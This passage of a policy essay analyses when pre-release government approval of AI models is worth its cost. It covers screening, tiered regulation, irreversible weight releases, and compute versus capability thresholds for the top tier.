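Approval is worth its cost at a much lower level of harm when a larger share of the models reviewed are dangerous. A government can raise that share by using a cheap screen to choose which models to review. Suppose a screen picks out 100 of the 1,000 models in the example, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. Approval would be worth its cost for those 100 if the harm exceeded about $7 billion, compared with about $600 billion for the other 900.

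Reviewing the 100 costs about $39 billion, compared with $399 billion for all 1,000. The test catches an average of 5.4 dangerous models instead of six. If the screen is cheap and accurate, the government gives up a tenth of the protection and saves nine-tenths of the cost.

Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar result for products already on sale. The regulator in their model cares more about consumers than about firms' profits, so it tends to be too cautious. They would let it ban a product without proof of harm only when the expected harm is very large. When the expected harm is small, they would limit its budget for investigations, because it would otherwise investigate too much.

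Small harms alone don't justify a low tier, since review may also cost little. Suppose one hiring tool in five is badly biased and would do $50 million of harm. A review costs $1 million, a wrongful refusal costs $10 million, and the test is as accurate as before. Compared with free release, approval then prevents $6 million of harm per tool at a cost of $1.4 million. But if self-declaration and fines already prevent half the harm, and the test would have caught all of that half, approval prevents only another $1 million per tool, which is less than it costs. The case for a lighter rule therefore depends on that rule working, which is why weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law matters.

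### Where the sum fails

Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous. Changing the guess from one in ten to one in 1,000 raises the threshold a hundredfold, so the calculation can support almost any policy. It is more useful for showing which facts would settle the argument. Anterola and colleagues suggest that incident reports under California's and the EU's laws could improve such estimates, so supporters and opponents of approval both have a reason to want disclosure.

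The sum also leaves out whether officials can correct a mistake. If they refuse a safe model, they can approve it next month, but they can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose effects become clearer only after they start, when undoing them is costly. In such cases, waiting has a value that an average leaves out. An average also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, though a society can absorb the smaller loss far more easily.

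To add deaths to the other harms, officials have to assign them a dollar value. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so the $66.5 billion threshold equals about 5,000 deaths. Many people would want to require approval for a model that could kill far fewer.

Finally, the gains and losses fall on different people. Guerreiro and colleagues separate harm to a model's users, who can decline to buy it, from harm to everyone else. A patient whose hospital shuts down during a cyberattack may never have used the model involved. The same problem arises between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that leading developers have sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all. A country that keeps a model out loses its benefits, while criminals abroad can still use it to attack that country.

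### Combining the options

Governments can combine these options by relying on guidance and existing law for most uses, requiring self-declaration for listed uses such as hiring, making large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and reserving approval for a few models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends this kind of mixture for the United Kingdom, with duties on frontier developers alongside rules on particular uses. Even a sceptic such as Lorica (2026), who prefers existing law for AI applications and considers a catastrophe unlikely, calls short delays for safety tests "a reasonable compromise" in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

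For the top tier, Guerreiro and colleagues propose two decisions. The regulator first chooses between immediate release, when uncertainty is low, and a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system more widely or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, but it must be able to end the trial. If a release can't be reversed, as with published weights, a trial has no value in their analysis, and the regulator should allow release only if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm.

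Limited access can also replace outright refusal. In the first example, if wrongly restricting a safe model costs $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion, the threshold falls from $66.5 billion to about $54 billion. This assumes the restriction stops criminals completely. By Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, a developer would have to cut harmful exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. That would require reliable identity checks and good protection against stolen accounts.

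Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability, withdrawal and approval, and conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. That advice doesn't suit AI models with published weights, because officials can't withdraw the weights once they are out.

Mixed schemes also need someone to do the testing. Lorica doubts that governments can hire enough experts and warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave high grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards.

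### Deciding who belongs in the top tier

Risk rises gradually, but a legal threshold puts two nearly identical models under different rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts whose work shaped SB 53, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the danger that should bring scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that people disagree about whether it is worse to burden a harmless company or miss a dangerous one. Setting a threshold therefore carries risks similar to those of wrongly refusing or wrongly approving a model.

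Training computation is the easiest measure, but developers can avoid it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. The thresholds in current laws don't count computation used when the model runs. Officials also mostly rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent system for verifying them in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

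*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems, and argues that the burden would be small because a few companies train such models once or twice a year. Releases have since become more frequent. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of 2026, and each would have needed a review.

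A capability test measures the danger more directly. Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack, within 100 million tokens. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met that threshold in April 2026. At the time, OpenAI had a formal threshold for cyber risk and Anthropic did not, although Anthropic did restrict Mythos.

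Chance would still decide some cases. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky result doesn't determine a model's tier. But with the method they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Two equally capable models could therefore end up in different tiers because one got lucky. More attempts would reduce the problem, and officials could review any model that came close.

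Screening models first by computation and then by a capability test would combine the strengths of both, but a model below the computing threshold would never reach the capability test. Officials would need the power to call in such models and to update the capability test as models improve. S. 2938 leaves little room for this, since Congress would have to approve any new definition. Officials can easily change the threshold in the federal review, but only in secret.
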